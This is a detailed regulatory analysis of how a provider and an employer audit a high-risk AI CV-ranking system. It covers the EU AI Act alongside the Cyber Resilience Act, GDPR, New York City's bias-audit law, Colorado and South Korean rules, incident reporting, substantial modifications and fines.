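The Cyber Resilience Act covers software as well as connected devices. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the high-risk rules for recruitment systems. Under Article 42(3) of the AI Act, a high-risk system that meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15. There are three conditions:

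- The product meets the essential security requirements.
- The manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet theirs.
- The declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act demonstrates the level of security that Article 15 requires.

Because of the last condition, a general security check is not enough. If A's declaration covers passwords and software updates but not hidden instructions in CVs, A has not demonstrated the protection that a ranker needs under Article 15. The shortcut also does not cover Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements.

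The Cyber Resilience Act excludes products under the Medical Devices Regulation, so D cannot use it and has to prove the security of its stroke software under device law and Article 15 of the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act covers A's ranker if B installs it as software, but probably not if B only opens it in a browser. Where both Acts apply, A normally checks cybersecurity as part of its internal control under the AI Act. However, certain products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as important or critical must follow that Act's stricter procedures for their security.

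### Very large online platforms

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. Each year they must pay for an audit and assess the risks their services pose to society, and they must reduce those risks.

Suppose a professional networking site of that size uses AI to rank applicants for employers. According to the recitals of the 2026 amendment, the risk assessment, countermeasures and audit under the Digital Services Act are the "first point of entry" for assessing such a system. Commission officials would therefore start with these, but the AI Office could still investigate and penalise a breach of the AI Act.

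The platform still has to complete internal control before it releases the ranking system. The annual audit will probably provide little evidence for this, because it covers the whole service and may not test how well the system ranks nurses or electricians. An auditor should find out whether the earlier audit tested the ranking system and, if so, which version.

According to the recitals, authorities may use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Platforms must still publish their audit reports, though they may remove confidential parts.

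### Whether medical devices should leave the AI Act

On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed simpler rules for medical devices. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, reports that an evaluation had attributed unnecessary costs, bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices to the current rules. The proposal would make device law the primary framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

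Parliament had already tried to move the AI requirements into sectoral law during the negotiations on the 2026 amendment. The Council wanted to keep both sets of rules, and its position prevailed, as the industry association MedTech Europe reported in May. The requirements moved into sectoral law only for machinery.

The device reform has reopened the question. Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's proposal in its vote on 3 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Council's position, agreed on 8 December, includes plans to streamline the rules for devices that use AI. The Brussels Times' *EU takes major step on medical device rules, shifting recertification focus* (2026) reports that negotiations can begin once the full Parliament has adopted its position. None of this is law yet, so D has to prepare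 for the AI Act as it stands.

Manufacturers want a single set of rules, written and enforced by people who know medical devices. At present D has to apply two tests to every update, one for changes under device law and one for substantial modifications under the AI Act, and the results may differ. The extra work can delay a useful product. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* (2026), MedTech Europe argued that Parliament's earlier plan would not have deleted or weakened the high-risk requirements for medical devices. If so, the dispute is about which law should contain those requirements.

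The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, disagrees. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, it warned in September that the reform must not become a pretext for removing the AI rules. In *Medizinprodukte*, it criticised the Council's position in December for lower AI safety requirements and fewer independent checks. It proposed instead cheaper, lighter checks for manufacturers with a proven record. Both associations have money at stake, since TÜV companies sell assessments and MedTech Europe's members pay for them.

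Another argument against sector-only rules is that they could make firms duplicate work. Section A still contains 11 product laws. If each had its own AI requirements, a firm that sells one speech-recognition component to makers of toys, lifts and medical devices might have to prove the same things in three different ways.

The industry has a strong case that the paperwork is duplicated, but a weaker one that the substantive requirements are, because device law says little about bias in training data or about radiologists who trust a machine too much. Moving the requirements would do little harm if the reform copied the machinery model, with named articles, a consistent level of protection and a fixed date. If the reform only imposed a duty to take the AI Act into account, as in aviation, patients' protection would depend on the rules the Commission later chose to write. Article 2(13) could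 remove much of the duplication without that risk, and the Commission has not yet had to use it.

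## Rules outside the EU that reach the same system

If firm A also sells its CV ranker in South Korea and the United States, much of the evidence it has gathered for the EU will be useful there too. Of the five regimes in this table, only New York City's requires an outside audit, and that duty falls on A's customers.

| Regime | What it would require | Outside audit compulsory? | EU evidence to reuse |
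|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI, with the HUDERIA method | Nothing directly, since the treaty binds states and HUDERIA is voluntary | No | A's risk file, and customers' DPIAs and FRIAs |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | If the ranker is "high-impact": risk management, explanations, user protection, human oversight and records | No, though the Act encourages certification | Risk file, instructions for use, oversight tests |
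| Colorado's SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 | Documentation for customers, notice of important updates, and records kept for three years | No | Instructions for use, change records |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | From employers: a bias audit less than a year old, a published summary and notice to applicants | Yes | Test code and results by sex, but rarely results by ethnic origin |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nothing, unless a customer's contract requires it | No | Most of the AI Act file |

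### The Framework Convention and HUDERIA

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty obliges states to ensure that AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to adopt measures for assessing and reducing its risks. It enters into force only after five signatories, including three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and it binds only the parties that ratify. Each party can either apply the treaty's obligations to private firms or address the risks from those firms' AI in another way, so A has to check the national law in each customer's country. The EU intends to implement the treaty through the AI Act.

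HUDERIA is a voluntary method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's AI committee adopted it in November 2024. An assessor first studies the system's context to decide how much assessment the system needs, then consults the people it could affect, assesses the possible harms and plans measures against them. For each harm, the assessor considers how serious it is, how many people it would affect, whether it is reversible and how likely it is.

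A city council could use HUDERIA to prepare its FRIA. The consultation would be extra work, but it might reveal problems that A's tests missed.

### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and also covers foreign firms whose AI affects the Korean market or its users. Its list of high-impact uses includes evaluations that significantly affect people's rights, such as those made in hiring. The ranker therefore probably counts, and A can ask the science ministry to confirm. A would have to tell customers in advance that the product uses AI, manage its risks, provide for human oversight and be able to explain its results as far as technically feasible. Firms only have to try to assess effects on fundamental rights and to obtain certification. Fines go up to 30 million won (under €20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year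 before imposing them. Larger foreign firms must also appoint a representative in Korea.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which many guides still describe, never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that it drops the 2024 Act's impact assessment requirement. The replacement applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by xAI could delay the new law, but in July National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the date.

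*Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), as signed, requires A to tell employers the ranker's intended uses, its known harmful uses, the categories of its training data, its limitations, and how to monitor it and conduct human review. A's EU instructions for use already contain most of this. The employer must tell applicants about the ranker beforehand. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, the employer must also describe the ranker's role in the decision and explain how to request corrections and a human review.

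The employer has to offer that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", but the reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and must not default to the system's output. A test with hidden errors, like the one described for employer B's office, would be good evidence of whether reviewers default to the output.

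Colorado also exposes A to more liability than the EU does. In a discrimination case under state law, the court divides liability between developer and deployer according to each one's share of the fault. A is liable only if the employer used the ranker as A intended or agreed, but A then cannot use a contract to pass liability for its own acts to the employer.

### The NIST framework

NIST, the US government's standards institute, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework has four functions: Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (the system's context and risks), Measure (tests) and Manage (decisions about the risks). A's quality management system, risk file and test reports provide evidence for all four. NIST does not certify firms against the framework, so a supplier's claim to be "NIST certified" for AI is false.

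The 2024 Colorado Act would have given firms that followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 a possible defence in some cases. Colorado's new law mentions neither, but American customers may still ask about ISO/IEC 42001.

### How New York City's bias audit works

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires audits of automated tools that employers use to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion. The city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives A's score the same weight as several other factors can therefore use the ranker without an audit, while a competitor that gives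 the score the most weight needs one.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined. These are four of the 14 combined groups in the city's own example:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
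| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

In the example, only the last ratio is below the four-fifths mark, and it is based on 17 people. If one more of them had been selected, the ratio would have been 0.90. The auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, but the published summary must still give the group's number of applicants and selection rate.

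An auditor should also check that the tables agree with each other. In the city's example, the tool selects 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants in one table and 172 of 395 in another.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a disparity in who the employer selects. Suppose 520 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women score above the median, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.92. If the employer then interviews the top 420 people, 240 men and 180 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.75. The published audit would still show 0.92.

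The law sets no minimum ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law does not require employers to act on a bad result, though discrimination law still applies.

### Who may carry out the audit

Three kinds of connection disqualify an auditor under the city's rule:

- involvement, past or present, in using, developing or distributing the tool
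- employment by the vendor or by an employer that uses or wants to use the tool, at any point during the audit
- a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in any of those firms

A's own staff may carry out the whole conformity assessment in the EU, but they could not do this audit, and neither could a consultant who had helped build the ranker. However, the city keeps no list of approved auditors and does not test their competence. A may also choose and pay the auditor of its own tool, and employers may then use the result, even though A has the most to gain from a good figure.

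The choice of data also limits what the audit can reveal. Auditors must normally use results from real applicants. They may pool these results from several employers, even ones hiring for different kinds of job. An employer can rely on pooled data only if it contributed its own or has never used the tool. Auditors may use test data when there are too few real results, but the city does not let them guess anyone's sex or ethnic origin.

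A's European results by sex could go into such a pool, but its results by ethnic origin probably could not, because few European employers collect that information and those that do are unlikely to use the American categories.

### The search of 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023, as job seekers would but without submitting applications. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and recorded anything that might be relevant, which the researchers then checked.

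| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With vacancies in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without vacancies there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The study does not show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that theirs were not covered. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer needed one, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

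The findings are also limited because the sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, the law had been in force for only a few months, and employers may send notices by email after someone applies. The researchers also included employers whose audits they already knew about, so 5% may overstate how common publication was.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. This could mean the tools were mostly fair, but employers also had a reason to withhold bad results, since a rejected applicant could use them in court. In a related study, auditors told researchers that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

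Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits* (2025) and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This can be consistent with the earlier result, which is a share of ratios rather than of audits. If 3% of ratios were below 0.8 and each audit contained 20 independent ratios, about 46% of audits would have at least one below 0.8.

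Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or ethnic origin was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far a ratio could move if all the missing people belonged to one group. In the city's example, 250 people are missing from the tables, and the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could be as low as 170 ÷ 640 ÷ 0.517 ≈ 0.51 (if the tool selected none of them) or as high as 420 ÷ 640 ÷ 0.517 ≈ 1.27 (if it selected them all). The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. Under it, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could fall below 0.8, compared with 28% if the missing people resembled the rest.

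In at least one audit, the applicants' scores in the test data came from a random number generator, so they could not show how the tool treats anyone.

### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department.

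The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. These may involve fewer than 17 companies, and nobody has ruled on them, but the gap is too large to be explained by differences of opinion. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

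The choice of companies was a weakness in itself. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that the 32 came from lists of employers known to have published audits. A company that had ignored the law completely would not have been on them. (Both writers work for DCI, which sells these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.)

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) predicted that the department would enforce more aggressively under a new commissioner with more money and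 staff, though that forecast covers all the department's work.

### What carries over to EU self-assessment

New York employers decide whether their own tools need an audit, just as EU providers decide whether their own systems are high-risk. The AI Act leaves less room for discretion, because the ranker is high-risk no matter how much weight an employer gives its scores. But researchers looking for products that providers had judged to be outside Annex III would get the same null result as the Cornell students, because those products are not in the EU database.

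Enforcement that waits for complaints is likely to fail in the EU too, because rejected applicants there also seldom know enough about a tool to complain about it. The Comptroller found 17 potential problems where the city had found one. Market surveillance authorities could miss problems in the same way, since they will often have to judge providers from documents. An inspector should at least recalculate the main figures from the raw counts.

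Other parts of the New York experience do not apply in the EU. Local Law 144 puts the duty on employers, who rarely have access to the model or its training data, while the AI Act puts it on the provider, who usually has more access. The Act also covers much more than selection rates and requires the provider to act on the bias it finds. Because A does not have to publish its bias results in the EU, it has less reason to avoid measuring bias, but the public cannot check the results.

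New York City's experience gives little support to either side of the debate over compulsory outside audits. Independent auditors there produced many uninformative reports because the rules required so little of them, and the city never tested a demanding audit with active enforcement.

### Why a foreign assessment does not count in the EU

A New York bias audit or a Korean certificate can go into A's technical documentation as evidence, but it cannot replace any part of the conformity assessment. Each assesses something different from the conformity assessment, and the assessor is not accountable to any EU authority. A member state can withdraw a notified body's designation for poor work, but it has no such power over a testing company in Korea.

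Article 39 of the AI Act allows an assessment body from outside the EU to do a notified body's work if the EU has an agreement with its country and the body either meets the requirements in Article 31 or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. The EU already has mutual recognition agreements with several countries, including the United States and Japan, but they cover specified products such as radio equipment. None appears to extend to the AI Act so far.

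Such agreements also must be updated when the rules change. The EU and Switzerland had not updated theirs when the EU's new medical device rules took effect in May 2021. Swiss manufacturers immediately needed a representative in the EU, and the Swiss assessment body lost its recognition for devices.

Article 39 matters for biometric systems and regulated products, which may need a notified body, but not for a CV ranker. An American competitor of A could carry out internal control in Denver if it tested against the AI Act's requirements and appointed an authorised representative in the EU. A notified body may pay a foreign laboratory to run tests if the provider agrees, but the notified body remains fully responsible for the results.

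ISO standards can make foreign evidence easier to use. If laboratories in Seoul and Berlin follow the same test method and report the same details, an assessor in one city can understand and repeat tests done in the other. National accreditation bodies also recognise one another's accreditations through international arrangements, so a German customer should be able to rely on an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Korea about as much as on one from Germany.

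These arrangements do not bind market surveillance authorities, and ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity in the EU. A common test method also cannot determine what result is good enough. Even if two laboratories agreed that women's selection rate is 0.75 times men's, A would face different legal questions in New York, Denver and Berlin.

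## Running one audit programme and keeping it valid after release

A single audit programme tests one version of the ranker and adapts the results to each set of rules. If firm A and employer B ran a separate project for each set, they would pay for the same bias test several times, and the reports would probably describe different versions of the ranker. They have to run the programme together, because A controls the software and B controls the recruitment.

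### Who does what, and when

This plan assumes that A wants to release a new ranker soon after the high-risk rules start to apply on 2 December 2027.

| Step | Owner | Months before release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List and classify every recruitment product in sale or use | A's head of product, B's head of recruitment | 12 |
| 2. Agree the scope, the regimes and the pass marks | A's compliance lead, with B | 11 |
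| 3. Sign agreements with suppliers and open test access | A's purchasing lead | 10 |
| 4. Test a frozen version for accuracy, bias and security | An independent tester | 5 |
| 5. Write the DPIA and test human oversight on the same version | B's head of recruitment | 4 |
| 6. Fix the faults, retest and decide on release | A's release officer | 3 |
| 7. Complete internal control, sign the declaration and register | A's managing director | 1 |
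| 8. Approve the first use | B's HR director | 0 |
| 9. Monitor, report incidents and judge changes | A's monitoring lead, B's head of recruitment | From the first day |

B's data protection officer should advise on the DPIA but not be responsible for it, since the officer also has to check it. The gap between steps 4 and 7 matters more than the exact dates, because if test results arrive a week before launch, everyone involved has a reason to call a serious fault minor.

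### The evidence matrix

In this table, "full" means that the same evidence can go into the file unchanged, and "partial" means that it needs additions.

| Evidence | AI Act | GDPR | ISO/IEC 42001 | New York City | Colorado | Usual addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk file | Full | Partial | Partial | None | Partial | B's own processing, for the DPIA |
| Bias test | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Results by the American ethnic categories |
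| Oversight test | Full | Partial | Partial | None | Partial | Proof that recruiters open low-ranked CVs |
| Logs | Full | Partial | Full | Partial | Partial | Deletion dates, and three years' storage for Colorado |
| DPIA | Partial | Full | Partial | None | None | Harms beyond data protection, for a FRIA |
| FRIA, if required | Full | Partial | Partial | None | None | Necessity of the processing |
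| Supplier contracts | Full | Partial | Full | None | Partial | Terms for processors of personal data |

A document is rarely rated "full" under any regime other than the one that requires it. Raw counts, test code and interview notes are easier to reuse across regimes than finished reports. A and B should therefore keep one register that lists each piece of evidence with its date, its version number and the files that rely on it. When A replaces version 4.1, the register shows which conclusions are out of date.

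A city council can now prepare its FRIA using the draft of the official template. Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments on the draft until 15 January 2027 and that deployers will have to use the final version.

### Choosing auditors and getting them access

The audit team needs someone who can test a model, someone who knows the law and someone who has hired people. The organisation can ask each candidate for an old audit report with the client's name removed. It is a bad sign if the report contains no failed tests or omits the number of cases tested.

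A pays the auditor of its own product, so the contract has to protect the auditor's independence:

- The fee does not depend on the result or the launch date.
- The auditor reports to A's board, not to the product team.
- A may correct facts in a draft but may not delete findings.
- The auditor chooses the test cases and keeps them secret.
- Whoever designs a repair does not retest it.

Changing auditors every few years also helps, though a new team needs time to learn the system. B could share the fee with A's other customers in return for the full report, which would give the auditor a client who wants to hear about faults.

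Access to suppliers is harder to arrange late. In 2026 the European Union made it possible to fine a supplier that fails to sign the required written agreement on information and access, which strengthens A's position in negotiations. The agreement should let A's auditor run tests, since standard terms of service may forbid them. It should also commit the supplier to answer within a day after an incident.

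### Writing findings and deciding what blocks release

A useful finding lets someone who was not there repeat the test. It gives the requirement, the version tested, what the auditor did, the result, the likely cause, the person who must fix it and the deadline. "Bias controls need strengthening" includes none of these. A better finding would be: "Version 4.2 shortlisted 41 of 100 qualified applicants with foreign degrees and 62 of 100 with domestic ones. The parser did not recognise 23 of the foreign universities."

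A should decide which findings block release before it sees any. Four kinds should:

- The ranker misses a pass mark.
- The results come from a different version.
- The risk file contains a serious harm with no tested measure against it.
- The logs cannot reconstruct a decision, because A could then not investigate an incident.

A typing error in the instructions can wait for the next update. The release officer may disagree with the auditor about severity but should have to write down why. B decides separately whether to put the ranker into use, and shouldn't do so if the recruiters failed the oversight test, even if the ranker itself is sound.

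### What it costs

The best-known estimates date from 2021, three years before the Act had its final text.

| Estimate | Amount | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission's proposal for the Act, April 2021 | €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements, €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, and €5,000 to €8,000 a year for a user's human oversight | An average high-risk system worth about €170,000 |
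| A study for the Commission led by the think tank CEPS, 2021 | €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system, then €71,400 a year | The firm has no such system |
| The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, July 2021 | Up to €400,000 | A firm with a turnover of €10 million and one high-risk system |

Most of the difference comes from the quality management system. A firm that already has one pays little extra for it, and a firm with ten products can spread the cost across them. A start-up with one product and no existing system has to bear the full cost on that product. The 2026 amendment lets smaller firms simplify parts of the work, which should bring the highest figures down.

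The lowest figures look too low for an audit that tests people as well as paperwork. The oversight test with 600 CVs, for example, would take 150 hours if three panel members, one reviewer and one reader who sees no recommendations each spent three minutes on every CV. At €60 an hour, that would cost €9,000, which is more than the Commission allowed for verification or for a year of human oversight.

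### Monitoring after release

Article 72 requires A to collect and analyse data on the ranker's performance throughout its life, in proportion to the risks. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), A must also analyse how the ranker interacts with other AI systems where relevant. A's monitoring plan might contain these checks:

| Check | Frequency | Result that makes A act |
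|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 2,000 secret test CVs | Every release | The lower end of the 95% interval is below 88% |
| Selection rates by sex and age for each kind of job, as totals from customers | Quarterly | A gap that did not appear before release |
| Good applicants found in random samples of low-ranked CVs | Monthly | More than the risk file assumed |
| Complaints and overrides | Weekly | Several with the same cause |
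| Scores for the same few hundred CVs | Weekly | A change that no release explains |

The second and third checks depend on customers, so A has to put them in its contracts. An auditor can test the plan by introducing a batch of altered results and seeing who reports a problem.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) shows how updating one system can affect another. (CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported the series.) In the paper's example, a hospital's risk-scoring software gets a planned update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. A second system uses those scores to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward, and its alarms may get worse even though that system hasn't changed. The same could happen at B if an interview tool takes A's scores as an input.

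### Reporting serious incidents

A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The last matters most for a ranker because it includes discrimination.

A must report as soon as it has established that the ranker caused the incident or that this is reasonably likely. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the latest deadlines in the first three rows. The deadlines in the other two rows come from other laws that may apply to the same event.

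| Event | Report goes to | Latest time after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or disruption of critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority | 2 days |
| Death | Market surveillance authority | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | Market surveillance authority | 15 days |
| Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Data protection authority | 72 hours |
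| Actively exploited vulnerability, if the Cyber Resilience Act covers the product | Cybersecurity authorities | 24 hours for a first warning |

A should prepare for the two-day limit. "Widespread infringement" includes certain breaches by one firm that harm people in at least three member states at once. If A sells across Europe, a biased release could easily harm people in that many states.

The reporting period may also start before A knows of the incident, since Article 73 refers to when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. If B notices on Monday that the ranker has rejected everyone over 60 and tells A on Friday, A would be wise to count from Monday. In any case, B has to inform A immediately, and then the authority. If B cannot reach A, B takes over the reporting duty.

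It is much less clear when a bad result becomes a reportable breach. A has days to decide whether a shortlist was discriminatory, a question that may take a court two years. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies the difficulty of applying the threshold uniformly as a key problem. The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on the definition but does not appear to have finalised it.

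Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, so A should send one when in doubt. A's lawyers may object that a claimant could use it against A, but a late report would look worse.

After reporting, A must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the ranker in a way that could hide the cause. Engineers will want to repair the fault within the hour, so the incident procedure should require them first to save a full copy and call the person who notifies the authority.

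### Planned changes and substantial modifications

A can retrain its ranker without a new conformity assessment if it planned the retraining properly, because only an unplanned change can be a substantial modification.

Suppose A's initial assessment and technical documentation provide for monthly retraining on new CVs of the same kind, with the same model design. Each version must pass the bias tests, and the lower end of the 95% interval for its accuracy on 2,000 test CVs must be at least 88%.

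| Version | Correct labels | Accuracy | Lower end of the interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1,840 | 92.0% | 90.7% | Release |
| March | 1,816 | 90.8% | 89.5% | Release |
| April | 1,780 | 89.0% | 87.6% | Keep the March version |

The March version needs no new assessment. A may not release the April version under the plan, and it cannot lower the limit to 85% to allow the release, because the initial assessment did not cover that limit.

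The limits refer to the version A first assessed because, if each version only had to be within one percentage point of the last, accuracy could fall from 92% to 80% in a year without any check failing. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reviews of whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. The Act does not require such a review, but A should rerun the full set of tests every year, since the monthly checks cover only what A thought to measure.

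In June, A adds a feature that analyses recorded video interviews and feeds a score into the ranking. The feature needs a new conformity assessment before release because the initial assessment and tests covered only text. Sound and images bring new risks for people with strong accents, speech impediments or poor cameras. The purpose in A's documents also changes, from ranking CVs to judging interviews. Article 5 bans inferring emotions in the workplace, so A must make sure the feature does not do this. A must also check whether the feature counts as biometric, which could require assessment by a notified body.

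According to the Commission's *Blue Guide* on product rules, as CERRE summarises it, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that a change does not affect. A could therefore keep its test results for reading CVs but would have to retest the final ranking, because the video score alters it.

Other changes are harder to judge. CERRE describes several without settling them, so the answers here are the cautious ones:

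| Change | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| B changes the scoring weights in A's settings screen | No, if A assessed the whole range of settings |
| A's supplier replaces the language model | Yes, unless the initial assessment planned for the replacement and its tests |
| B uses a ranker assessed for shop assistants to hire managers | Probably, if A's documents limit it to shop assistants |
| B adds attendance records and ranks its own staff for promotion | Yes, and B becomes the provider |

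A might respond by planning for almost any change, and CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment. A plan that says "we may improve the model" should not count, because nobody can test it. An auditor can test a stated limit by asking A to build a version that deliberately breaks it, then checking whether the release process stops that version.

CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the regime so that firms do not delay improvements. The concern is fair, because a rule that makes every repair expensive discourages firms from fixing known faults. Clear limits would address this concern better than a loose definition.

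### Systems already on the market

The exemption in Article 111 for designs first sold before 2 December 2027 covers operators, so B is also exempt from the deployer's duties for such a ranker. A could lawfully sell an unchanged old design to a new private customer in 2029 without a conformity assessment. Employers should ask every supplier when the product was first sold and whether it has passed a conformity assessment.

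The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that older systems fall under the rules once their providers substantially modify them. A recital of the original Act supports this by treating "significant change" as equivalent in substance to substantial modification. But the definition of a substantial modification depends on what was planned in the initial conformity assessment. An exempt system never had one, so it is uncertain whether monthly retraining ends the exemption. A could argue that the design stays the same when only the data change. Adding video interviews would end the exemption in any case.

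### What authorities can demand and order

A market surveillance authority can demand files and code from A. General product law also allows it to inspect without notice and buy products under a cover identity, so an official could pose as an employer and send the ranker test CVs. Anyone, including a rejected applicant, can complain to the authority.

If the ranker does not comply with the rules, the authority can order A to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. For software on A's servers, a recall can mean switching it off. If A does nothing, the authority can ban the ranker nationally. Other member states then have three months to object, and the Commission settles any dispute. The authority can issue such orders even after the ranker passes its conformity assessment, since Article 82 covers systems that comply but still present a risk.

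The AI Office has these powers over systems it supervises, such as a ranker built by the company that made the underlying model. It can also seal premises during an inspection, accept binding commitments and impose daily penalties. When a national authority asks the Office to look into such a system, the Office has four months to say whether it will act.

Information moves between the authorities in several ways:

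- When A reports a discrimination incident, the market surveillance authority must inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights, which include equality bodies and data protection authorities.
- If the documentation those bodies obtain through the market surveillance authority isn't enough, they can ask for technical tests of the ranker.
- They keep any power they already have to question A or B directly.
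- If a national authority cannot get information about the general-purpose model inside a high-risk system, the AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

The AI Office may use information from its own investigations only for the purposes of the AI Act, so a data protection authority would probably have to gather its own evidence for a GDPR case. A and B should still assume that a statement to one authority will reach the others, and keep a record of what they tell each one.

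### Fines and actual cases

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| AI Act: a banned practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act: a provider's or deployer's main duties | €15 million or 3% |
| AI Act: false or misleading information to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% |
| GDPR: no DPIA, or poor security | €10 million or 2% |
| GDPR: no lawful basis, or a breach of people's rights | €20 million or 4% |

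The maximum fine is normally a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher. Under the AI Act, the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms, and also to small mid-caps unless the breach involves a banned practice. The GDPR has no such rule. If A is a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, it could be fined up to €3 million for breaching a provider's main duties under the AI Act, but up to €20 million under the GDPR. An authority setting an AI Act fine must consider fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct. The Act's list of fines doesn't cover the fundamental rights impact assessment, so the penalty for a council that skips one depends on national law.

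The high-risk requirements do not apply yet, so no authority can have fined anyone for breaching them. The visible activity under the AI Act concerns general-purpose models. Uuk describes the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents, including how many there were and what the companies changed afterwards.

Data protection authorities have gone further with software that evaluates workers. In 2021 the Italian authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because it had not ensured that the algorithms rating its riders were accurate and fair. It fined the company another €5 million in 2024.

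The UK Information Commissioner's Office audited makers of AI recruitment tools with their consent and published the results in November 2024. It made almost 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out applicants with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed sex and ethnic origin from names. UK law is separate from EU law, but these audits are probably the best guide to what an inspector would look for at A.

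### Signs that a programme only produces documents

- The auditor never had a login to the ranker.
- Every finding concerns a missing document, and none concerns a wrong result.
- The budget has money for report writing but none for test CVs or people to judge them.

- A can supply percentages within an hour but needs weeks to find the counts behind them.
- The monitoring alarm has never gone off, and nobody has tried to set it off.
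- The incident procedure names someone who left the firm last year.
- B's DPIA and A's risk file contain the same paragraphs.

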